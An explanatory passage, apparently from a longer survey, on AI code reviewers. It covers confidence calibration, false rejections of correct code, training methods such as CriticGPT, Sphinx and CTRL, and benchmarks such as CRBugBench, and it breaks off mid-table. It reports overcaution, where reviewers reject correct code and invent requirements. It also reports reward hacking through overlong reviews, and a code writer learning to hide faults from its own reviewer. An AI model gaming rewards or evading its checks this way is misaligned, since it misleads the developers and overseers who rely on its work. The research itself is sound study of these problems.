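A review may also produce no findings because it never finished. If Anthropic's service crashes or runs out of time, its check on the PR still ends as neutral, and the error appears only in the title. A script that counts comments would treat this failure as a clean review.

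Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk, and warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Whether stated confidence is calibrated

The value rule needs accurate probabilities, but a model's `confidence_score` is just a number that it generates. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

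Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, 80% of the findings it gives a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Researchers often measure the error with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 if the finding is right and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. Expected calibration error groups findings by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If 6 of 10 findings with a confidence of 0.9 are right, the gap in that group is 0.3.

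Trębacz and colleagues published no calibration score for OpenAI's reviewer. The best evidence on stated confidence comes from Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They took 360 issues from Python projects, each with one patch that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked four reviewers for the probability that each patch would fail. The reviewers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 in Codex, worked without tools.

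The probabilities contained little information. A reviewer that always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 on these patches, because exactly half of them failed. The best of the four, GPT-5.5, scored about 0.22.

The reviewers' stated probabilities of failure also changed when they shouldn't have. One version of the prompt set equal penalties for approving a bad patch and rejecting a good one. Another made the penalty for approving a bad patch ten times as large, with the matching rule to reject any patch whose probability of failure was at least 1/11, or about 9%. The penalties should affect the decision but not the probability, since the patch is the same. Yet the stated probability moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer.

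Much of this movement was ordinary variation between runs. When Kudum and colleagues subtracted the movement between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, 2.0 to 6.8 points remained, and for DeepSeek the remainder could be due to chance. But some of the effect was real. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave a probability exactly equal to the threshold 37 times when the prompt included that threshold, and never when it didn't.

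The effect also led to worse decisions. With the tenfold penalty, rejecting every patch would have produced a loss of 1 unit per issue, while the reviewers' own decisions produced losses between 1.4 and 3.7. The researchers then took the probabilities from the equal-penalty prompt and applied the 1/11 rule in ordinary code. This reduced the loss to between 1.0 and 1.13, mostly because the rule rejected almost every patch.

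For a team using the value rule, this suggests asking the model for its confidence without mentioning costs, then applying the threshold in a script. But the experiment concerned whole patches, and a reviewer may be better at judging a specific bug it has just traced through the code.

A team can also correct a model's confidence scores afterwards. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a curve from the raw scores to how often the model turned out to be right. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) starts from the premise that models' confidence isn't well calibrated by default. In tests with 14 models on tasks such as program repair, measuring confidence on smaller parts of an edit and adjusting the curve locally improved calibration. Those scores were for code the models wrote, so the method would need testing on review findings. A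 simpler start is to record which findings developers confirm and compare the results with the stated confidence.

### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen studied what they call overcorrection, in which a model judges that correct code fails its requirement. They used 737 short Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models reviewed the programs without running them, under three prompts:

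- a verdict only, yes or no
- a verdict and an explanation
- a verdict, an explanation and, for rejected code, a fix

Most of the models became stricter when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to explain and fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates for the same three prompts were 26.2%, 34.1% and 36.0%. But Mistral Small 3.1 rejected slightly fewer correct programs when it had to explain. Across all the models and collections, the average rate of false rejections rose from 41.9% with the shortest prompt to 60.7% with the longest, while the share of buggy programs accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

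In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the model had made up. Most of the rest were about boundary cases or came from misreading the requirement, and few were about style.

These numbers overstate the problem for current models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked the programs themselves. The MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had "passed". The 533 MBPP tasks also contained only 91 different requirements, so one faulty program labelled correct could count against a reviewer many times.

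Farrag removed programs whose labels failed stronger tests and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. Even then, 79 of the remaining "correct" programs had real defects. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. A reviewer that rejects this program is right. The share of correct programs rejected depends heavily on how one treats such cases:

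| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last row may be slightly too favourable, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected. Undiscovered defects in accepted programs would make the reviewers look better than they are.

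In both studies, asking for an explanation and a fix multiplied false rejections by about 1.4 to 1.6 in every row, but this matters much less when the starting rate is low. Stronger models were also less sensitive to the requested format. Claude Opus 5.5's false rejections rose by 1.9 percentage points after the stronger tests, compared with 7.8 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

The longer prompt barely changed how many bugs the newer models caught, since they accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the models catch 9.9 of them with either prompt, and the longer one adds about 2 false rejections. In exchange, the developer gets explanations and fixes. When a model correctly rejected a program, its explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of cases, as judged by another model, and its fix passed the tests in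 93.1%.

Proposed fixes are riskier when the program is already correct. Among programs with no known defect, 28.9% of the fixes broke the program or failed to run, so developers should test a suggested fix before applying it.

Jin and Chen proposed using the fix to test the rejection. Their filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the same inputs. If both behave identically, or if only the fixed one fails, the filter overturns the rejection. In their study, this reduced false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's study, it overturned only 62 of 195 rejections, partly because many of the others were justified. The filter also let a few more buggy programs through in both studies.

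Giving the reviewer tools did not solve the problem by itself. Farrag had Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review the HumanEval programs with permission to execute code. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It used commands in 171 of 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run shows that the fix works, but not that the original was broken. A reviewer should first run the original on the input that supposedly breaks it.

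None of these prompts asked for a list of findings that could be empty, and a short function with a complete requirement is much easier to judge than a pull request, so the size of the effect in a real review is unknown. But the results suggest that changing a reviewer's output format can change its error rate even if the model stays the same, so a team that changes the format should measure false alarms again.

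## How models are trained to review

A language model can review code without special training, because its general training text includes a lot of code and many discussions of bugs. Developers train models further to reduce false alarms, or to make a small, cheap model do work that otherwise needs a large one. Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model generates several reviews, a program or another model gives each a score called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce reviews like those that scored well.

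When a model learns to write code, the reward can come from running tests on its program. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out that a review comment has no such test. Training a reviewer therefore requires code with known defects and a way to score critiques of it. It also requires some correct code, or the model could score well by flagging everything.

### Planting bugs in working code

Inserting a bug is the most direct way to know where it is. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a script to insert bugs into correct solutions to the short Python problems in MBPP. The script changed one place in a solution, for instance by swapping a comparison or shifting a number by one, and kept the altered copy if it failed a hidden test that the original passed. This produced 7,358 bugs across 726 problems. In the shop example, such a change might turn `total >= 50` back into `total > 50`.

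The model then has to call each program correct or give a counterexample, an input that makes it fail. The reward is

- 0.3 for the answer "correct", even if the program has a bug
- r for a valid counterexample to a buggy program
- 0 for anything else

A computer can check a counterexample by running it, so nobody has to judge the model's prose. If the model has a probability p of producing a valid counterexample, and the reward for one is r, then trying earns p × r on average. This beats the safe 0.3 for approving the code only when p > 0.3/r. With r = 1, the model should report a bug whenever p is above 30%. With r = 0.5, the threshold is 60%, and training would push the model to approve code that it had good reason to suspect. The reward therefore sets a threshold for reporting bugs before any user writes a prompt.

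Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate sample answers. The examples included correct programs so that it wouldn't learn to call everything buggy. After this stage, a small Qwen model recognised 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones, up from 62% and 71%. Half the programs in the reinforcement learning set are also correct.

Bugs made by changing one symbol are a narrow sample of what goes wrong in real software. Models can plant more varied bugs, but they don't do so automatically. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model learns both to plant bugs in a repository and to repair them. With a plain prompt, it planted superficial one-line bugs. Encouraging it to remove larger pieces of code or draw on the project's past changes produced better bugs for training. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports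 that planted bugs similarly become unrealistic when test results alone determine the reward, and counters this by tying them to reference examples. Both methods train models to repair code, but a reviewer trained on planted bugs could become good at spotting artificial edits while remaining mediocre at spotting real mistakes.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, OpenAI's best-known early reviewer, which relied on people to plant bugs and judge critiques. It was a version of GPT-4 meant to comment on code in ChatGPT's answers, not on pull requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It built CriticGPT to help the contractors because it expected that they would eventually be unable to spot ChatGPT's mistakes.

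The training went as follows:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as a reviewer would. The contractor was also asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The ratings covered whether a critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or nitpicked, and how helpful it was overall.
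3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The planted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed with each other less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code performed much worse in automated tests.

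CriticGPT also used a search when it wrote a review. It generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing k, without retraining the model, but they did not know which balance would be best for the contractors.

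To compare CriticGPT with people, the researchers had contractors from the same pool write their own reviews. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than planted ones, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The researchers thought the gap arose mainly because people wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models.

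Other contractors began with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than purely human ones. The contractors mostly filtered the model's comments, removing many and seldom adding their own.

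Inventing bugs remained CriticGPT's main weakness. It invented fewer than ChatGPT but still did so often, and a convincing false claim could lead a rater to mark down a good answer. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, which made the problem hard to fix through training.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. Where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critique may have swayed some of the raters. Even so, CriticGPT helped people find faults that the first contractor had missed.

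### The reviewer inside GPT-5-Codex

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained answers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* acknowledged that supervising future agents would require methods for long and complex tasks. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to review code as one of their tasks, rather than training a separate model to succeed CriticGPT. The new reviewer reasons before it answers, uses tools across the whole repository, and had to meet targets for precision and speed.

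OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) adds that the reviewer compares the stated purpose of a PR with the diff. In the evaluation on open-source projects mentioned earlier, experienced engineers rated comments for correctness and importance, and found GPT-5-Codex's comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. These ratings are fallible, but they are good evidence of higher precision. They are much weaker evidence about recall because they don't cover the bugs the reviewer missed.

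OpenAI has said more about the aims of this training than about the reward. In a talk, Trębacz said that the training must not depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the code, because agents write more and more of it. Trębacz also saw developers' reactions as a possible extra training signal, including whether they like a comment or change the code. Developers know the code and are affected by the result, but these judgements favour problems that are quick to confirm. Trębacz warned against focusing on what is measurable and neglecting the worst cases.

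Specialised training can also make a cheaper reviewer competitive, at least on code like its training data. Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models, worked with Cognition on a bug detector for the Windsurf code editor. Of the models Cognition tried, only Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough, but it was too slow and expensive to run while a developer waits. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning closed a smaller model's 0.09 F1 gap with Opus 4.6 on internal tests that resembled the training data. On other tests the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29 but remained large, so a team whose code differs from the training data can't assume the smaller model will match Opus 4.6.

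### Learning from merged pull requests

Project history contains real mistakes made by developers. Yang and colleagues, for example, took bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced them to the pull requests that introduced them. The old review comments on those pull requests are less dependable, because many are vague or have little to do with the code.

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used merged PRs without relying on the old comments. The team collected about 200,000 PRs in five programming languages and kept those that changed a single file and had a complete record. For each one, a model received the original code and a summary of what the change should achieve, and wrote its own version. The model then compared this version with the code the project had merged, and turned the differences into review comments. About 45,000 PRs remained after this process, and 41,700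 of them became training examples.

The differences also become a checklist. If the model's version of the coupon change lets the total go negative and the merged version stops it at zero, one item would be that the total must not be negative. For correct code, the only item is "No comment". After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the reference comments, reinforcement learning uses a reward that, in simplified form, is

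reward = γ × (checklist items that the review covers / all checklist items)

The factor γ penalizes length. It equals 1 while the review is reasonably short compared with the reference, and falls towards a fixed minimum as the review gets longer. A short review that covers three of four items scores 0.75, while a long one that covers all four with γ = 0.6 scores 0.6.

The penalty was necessary. Without it, checklist coverage barely changed, but the model wrote such long reviews that their word overlap with the reference comments fell from 11.5 to 3.3 on a common scale. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the trainers wanted.

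*Sphinx* reports these coverage scores, out of 100:

| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25.2 | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 41.1 | – |

The "up to 40%" improvement in the abstract is the relative gain for GPT-4o, which had only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added less than 2 points to each Qwen model's score. With a general model judge in place of the checklist, the smaller Qwen model scored 25.1, only 0.6 points lower, so the checklist itself may have contributed little.

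GPT-4o's large gain should also be interpreted with caution, because Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o for the model's part in the project, so the best-scoring reviewer learned from material that its own base model had generated. A difference from the merged code also isn't always a defect, since two programmers can solve the same problem in different ways. A reviewer trained on such comparisons might learn to object to sound code just because it differs from the merged version.

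### Rewarding a critique for the code it leads to

Tests can provide a reward without any reference comments. The simplest version checks only the verdict. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the model correctly judges a solution as right or wrong and 0 otherwise, and mixes these exercises with ordinary coding tasks. However, a correct verdict earns the full reward even if the explanation is nonsense.

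*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CTRL, that rewards a reviewer's explanations indirectly. It uses a writer and a critic, which both start as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The writer attempts a programming problem, the critic comments, and the writer revises its program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training updates only the critic, so any improvement has to come from better critiques.

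Most early critiques are useless, so the critic starts with supervised fine-tuning. It writes critiques with the test results in front of it, and then learns to produce the same critiques without them. Reinforcement learning follows. For each program the critic writes a group of critiques, and training compares each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

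If one of four critiques leads to a working program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful critique has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the successful critique more likely and the others less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critiques have no effect on training. The method therefore concentrates on programs where the quality of the critique makes a difference.

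On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the results after one round of critique were:

| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

All percentages are shares of the full problem set, except where marked as relative. Supervised fine-tuning taught the critic to fix more programs, but it also broke more. Only reinforcement learning, which penalized broken programs, improved both numbers. Five rounds with the final critic raised the share solved to 16.24%, which is the 106.1% relative improvement reported in the abstract. The same critic raised GPT-4o, a stronger writer, from 20.61% to 25.45% in five rounds.

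The gains were smaller on the easier MBPP+ problems, where one round added about a point. With GPT-4o as the writer on LiveCodeBench, the trained critic did worse than the untrained one (33.4% against 35.4%).

The reward also measures something slightly different from good reviewing. A critique that tells the writer to start again with a better method gets the same reward as one that finds the faulty line. Xie and colleagues found that revisions after their critic's comments differed more from the original program than revisions after self-critique, and they see this as a strength. It is a strength in a programming contest, but a developer maintaining software for a working shop would usually prefer the smallest repair.

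Tests can be wrong as well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public training collections in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so the error doesn't average out over many attempts. A critic could therefore earn full reward for steering the writer towards such a program.

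Later research has extended critic training to agents that work in whole repositories. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics raised the issue resolution rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Untrained critics of the same size helped less, which shows that most of the gain came from the training rather than from adding another model.

### A training checker and a deployed reviewer

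A reviewer can supply the reward when a model learns to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue against using the same reviewer for this and for developers' pull requests. They want the checker used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. A deployed reviewer should report much less so that it doesn't waste its users' attention.

Suppose a writer produces 100 programs, 20 of them faulty. A sensitive checker flags 19 of the faulty programs and 24 of the 80 correct ones. A cautious checker flags 10 faulty programs and 2 correct ones.

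| | Sensitive checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 19 of 43 (44%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Faulty programs among those accepted | 1 of 57 (2%) | 10 of 88 (11%) |

A developer would soon ignore the sensitive checker because of its false alarms. But if each accepted program earns a reward in training, the ten faulty programs that the cautious checker accepts will train the model that writes the code to produce more like them. The sensitive checker's false alarms waste no one's time in training, but they do discourage the model from writing programs like the 24 correct ones it flagged.

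The two jobs also differ in the information available. A checker used in training can receive extra details, such as exactly what the program must do, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer the developer's intentions from an incomplete description. If the reviewer were as certain as the checker, it would present guesses as requirements.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker may fail at both jobs. A writer trained against an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious or adopt a stylised way of coding that frustrates users and makes later reviews worse. They therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task. The argument is plausible, but they base it on their experience, not on a published comparison of one checker with two.

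### When the writer adapts to its reviewer

A model rewarded whenever a reviewer finds nothing wrong with its code can earn the reward by writing correct code or by writing code whose faults the reviewer overlooks. Training reinforces both equally, so the model can learn to do the second without any intention to deceive. In the shop, the model might wrap the division by the number of ratings in code that catches every error and returns zero. The page would no longer crash when a product has no ratings, but the code would also hide the error if a product's ratings were corrupted. A reviewer that mainly looks for crashes would approve it.

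The question is more pressing for OpenAI because Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and training on one task can affect the other. Trębacz said this creates a risk that the writer will avoid the reviewer "by default". Keeping the training checker separate from the deployed reviewer reduces the direct pressure on the writer to produce code the reviewer approves, but the writer and reviewer still share a model.

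Training one model to both write and review code can still work if something outside the model determines the reward. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained an agent to write code and verify it. When rewarded only for correct code, the agent solved 39.6% of tasks at the first attempt and had a verifier precision of 28.5%. Rewarding verification too, with credit for the individual checks in its tests, raised these figures to 43.0% and 41.7%. Removing the training on deliberately altered programs cut the share of solved tasks to 38.1%, the largest drop from removing any component. When a bug is planted, the agent's success depends on whether its tests catch the bug, whatever the agent claims about the code.

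Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether Codex, in everyday use, is learning to evade its own checks. As a proxy, they use the comparison described earlier, which found only a modest difference between the reviewer's results on PRs by Codex and on PRs by people. If Codex were learning to hide its mistakes, the rate at which the reviewer raises problems worth acting on should fall for Codex's PRs relative to people's PRs.

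The proxy could detect a large change but not a subtle one. The rate would also fall if Codex wrote better code, and it could stay level if Codex made more mistakes but hid a larger share of them. Bugs found after merging would be a more independent measure because they include those the reviewer missed. OpenAI reports that fewer merged PRs now need a later bug fix, which is encouraging, but it doesn't give separate figures for Codex-written and human-written code.

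## Tests on known bugs

Researchers can test a model as a reviewer by using a bug that surfaced after the code was merged. They give the model the change that introduced the bug, as it stood before the merge, and check whether it reports the bug. The author and the human reviewers all missed the bug, so a model that reports it has caught something they didn't. Many earlier tests instead compared a model's comments with those of the human reviewers.

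### Why agreement with human reviewers is a poor test

Human comments on old pull requests are an unreliable answer key. Many are questions, thanks or matters of taste, and they leave out any bug the reviewer missed. Two reviewers can also make the same point in different words.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from python-telegram-bot, a library for building chat bots. A human reviewer pointed out that a new check would crash on the input `[1]`. Codex raised the same problem and gave the same input. BLEU-4, a common measure of shared phrases, scored the match between the two comments at 0 out of 100, and a measure meant to capture meaning scored it at 55.

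The c-CRAB benchmark evaluates reviews with program tests instead of comparing texts. A model turns each human comment into a test that fails on the original change and passes on the version that resolved the comment. The review tool then writes a review, a coding agent revises the original change to follow it, and the test runs on the revised code. Of 1,313 human comments, 234 remained after filtering and validation.

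Claude Code's reviews led to passes on 32.1% of the tests and Codex's on 20.1%, with two other tools in between. The four tools together covered 41.5%. But two annotators judged 84% of a set of 92 comments from the tools useful, so the low scores seem to come largely from tools and people disagreeing about what deserves a comment. The tools wrote more than people did about robustness and testing, and less about design, documentation and maintainability.

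The tests are also written around the human reviewer's preferred solution. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the text of the code instead of running it. In one PR, a human reviewer objected to a field limited to 200 characters and asked for a type without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it, so it failed a test that checked for the unlimited type. On the 42 tests that run the code, Codex did as well as Claude Code (38.1% each).

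### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

A bug that someone later fixed is a firmer basis for a test. Suppose the shop merged its sort by rating, and months later a customer reported the crash. A developer fixes it like this:

```diff
 def average_rating(product):
-    return sum(product.ratings) / len(product.ratings)
+    return sum(product.ratings) / max(len(product.ratings), 1)
```

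In Git, the program that most projects use to record versions, the `git blame` command shows which earlier change last touched each line. For the removed line, that is the PR that added the sort by rating. This way of tracing bugs is called SZZ, after the initials of its inventors. A researcher can then give a reviewer that PR, with the repository as it was at the time, and hold back the fix.

SZZ identifies the last change to a line, which may not be the one that introduced the bug. If someone reformats the line after the bug is introduced, SZZ identifies the formatting change instead. If the fix only adds code, such as a check for an empty list, there is no removed line to trace. Researchers therefore have to check the results or accept that some will be wrong.

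### How CRBugBench works

The largest of these tests is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two proprietary repositories at one large company. Each task is a PR with a bug that people confirmed and fixed. The open-source tasks come in two groups of 500:

- Bugs caught before merging come from review comments that led the author to change the code. The researchers started with 1.4 million comment threads, filtered out comments by bots, comments by the PR's own author and rejected comments, and had a model discard those that weren't about bugs.
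- Bugs found after merging come from later fixes, which the researchers traced back with SZZ. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether the blamed change had really introduced the bug. This reduced 1,168 pairs of fixes and changes to 736, and further screening left 689.

People examined 40 of the resulting bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable. If the rest of the test is similar, even a perfect reviewer would score a little over 90%.

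The reviewer receives the PR's title, description and diff, plus the repository without its later history. It isn't told that there is a bug. It returns a list of findings ranked by severity, and three judge models decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug. The judges agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own labels on 40 reviews. The main score is the share of tasks in which the bug appears among the reviewer's top five findings.

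All the models in this table ran in the same coding tool, GitHub's Copilot CLI, with its standard review prompt:

| Model | Bugs humans caught before merging | Bugs humans missed | Average | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
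| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

Model review catches bugs that authors and human reviewers missed. Opus 5 found almost two thirds of them. Every model did better on the bugs that people had caught, so bugs that are hard for people to find tend to be hard for models too.

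### Where the 50% and 82.1% come from

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best model 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. All three figures depend on the even split between the groups. By definition, humans caught all the bugs in the first group and none in the second:

- humans alone: (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%
- Opus 5 alone: (79.6 + 64.2) / 2 = 71.9%
- both together: (100 + 64.2) / 2 = 82.1%

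The 50% therefore doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. Suppose a project's reviewers catch 80% of the bugs that are ever found. With the same detection rates, Opus 5 would catch 0.8 × 79.6 + 0.2 × 64.2 = 76.5%, fewer than the humans, and together they would catch 80 + 0.2 × 64.2 = 92.8%. The humans do better than Opus 5 whenever they catch more than about 76% of the bugs.

Yang and colleagues say that they found nearly equal numbers of the two kinds of bug while building the test, but that the balance will differ in projects with stricter or laxer review. The combined figure also holds only if people would review just as carefully when they can see a model's comments. For a team that wants to know what a model would add to its human reviews, the 64.2% is the most useful number because it doesn't depend on the balance between the two kinds of bug.

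### Five months of progress

The average rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July. The gain was 28 points on bugs that humans had missed and 20 points on bugs they had caught.

Some of this progress came from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 reported about two problems per PR and Opus 5 about six. If only the first finding counts, the average rose from 36.2% to 42.3%, a gain of 6 points instead of 24. Opus 5 may have detected more bugs or reported a larger share of the possible bugs it found. Developers benefit either way, but they have to read almost three times as many findings, and CRBugBench doesn't grade the extra ones.

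Smaller models offer a cheaper compromise. GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 78% of Opus 5's score at 21% of the cost.

### Proprietary code

The researchers also ran four of the strongest models on the proprietary tasks, where results fell by up to 25.5%, apparently meaning percentage points. Newer models again did better than older ones.

The proprietary repositories have more than 100,000 source files on average, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Their bugs are also harder to see. Only 22.8% were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. This difference explains about a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the rest comes from company-specific knowledge. Another possible reason is that models saw the open-source projects, including the later fixes, in training, whereas the proprietary code was certainly not in their training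 data.

### What makes a bug hard to find

To separate the influences on detection, the researchers fitted a statistical model and reported odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which an influence multiplies those odds. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a bug, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.6 raises them to 2.6, which is a chance of 2.6/3.6, or 72%.

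| Feature | Odds ratio for finding the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 |
| The PR is larger (by one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 |
| The PR fixes another bug, compared with adding a feature | 0.52 |
| The bug affects usability, compared with the program's function | 0.45 |

PRs that mixed several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and configuration, were also harder to review. Programming language and repository size made no significant difference once the other features were accounted for.

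The result for bug fixes is less obvious than the others. Yang and colleagues suspect that reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks. These findings are correlations, so splitting a large PR in two may help less than the odds ratio suggests, though it is worth trying.

People tended to be better than models at noticing maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

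### Where the reviews went wrong

A reviewer can miss a bug by never opening the right file, by opening it but reporting nothing there, or by reporting a different problem. The researchers counted these outcomes for six strong models. The models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of the runs, reported a problem in that file in 80.2%, and reported the bug itself in 56.2%.

In about 24 of every 44 misses, the model commented on the right file but described the wrong problem. It failed to open the file in only about 4. Opus 5 reported a problem in the right file in 91.9% of its runs and found the bug in 75%. Better repository search would therefore help less than it might seem, unless it also finds the other code that shows why the buggy line is wrong.

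The models spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and 8% running code. Running code sometimes revealed bugs that others had missed. While reviewing yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed code on some of them, and found that the changed code worked on only two of nine livestream pages. The researchers had restricted internet access, though evidently not completely, and a later audit of the runs found no cheating. Half of Opus 5's runs lasted past turn 35, compared with turn 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

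In a PR for Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. A comment in the code and the PR's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models accepted this as what it did. The same thing could happen in the shop:

```python
# Orders of 50 or more ship free
if total > 50:
```

Here the comment is the best clue to the bug, because it shows that the author intended something different from what the code does. In another case, a PR for the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

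### More effort, broader prompts and more agents

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to find more bugs. The simplest was to let the model reason for longer. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort setting from lowest to highest increased its score from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

Changing the prompt was much cheaper. The standard prompt encourages the model to report only important problems. A broader prompt, which asked for comprehensive findings ranked by severity, raised Opus 4.8's score by 5.8 points for about 10% more, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 5.3 points at a similar cost. The models ranked many of the additional real bugs in their top five. The broader prompt did not help Opus 5, which already reported a lot and whose average fell slightly, so prompting advice that helps one generation of models may not help the next.

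The researchers also tested arrangements with several agents, all built around GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Arrangement | Change, bugs humans caught | Change, bugs humans missed | Cost compared with one review |
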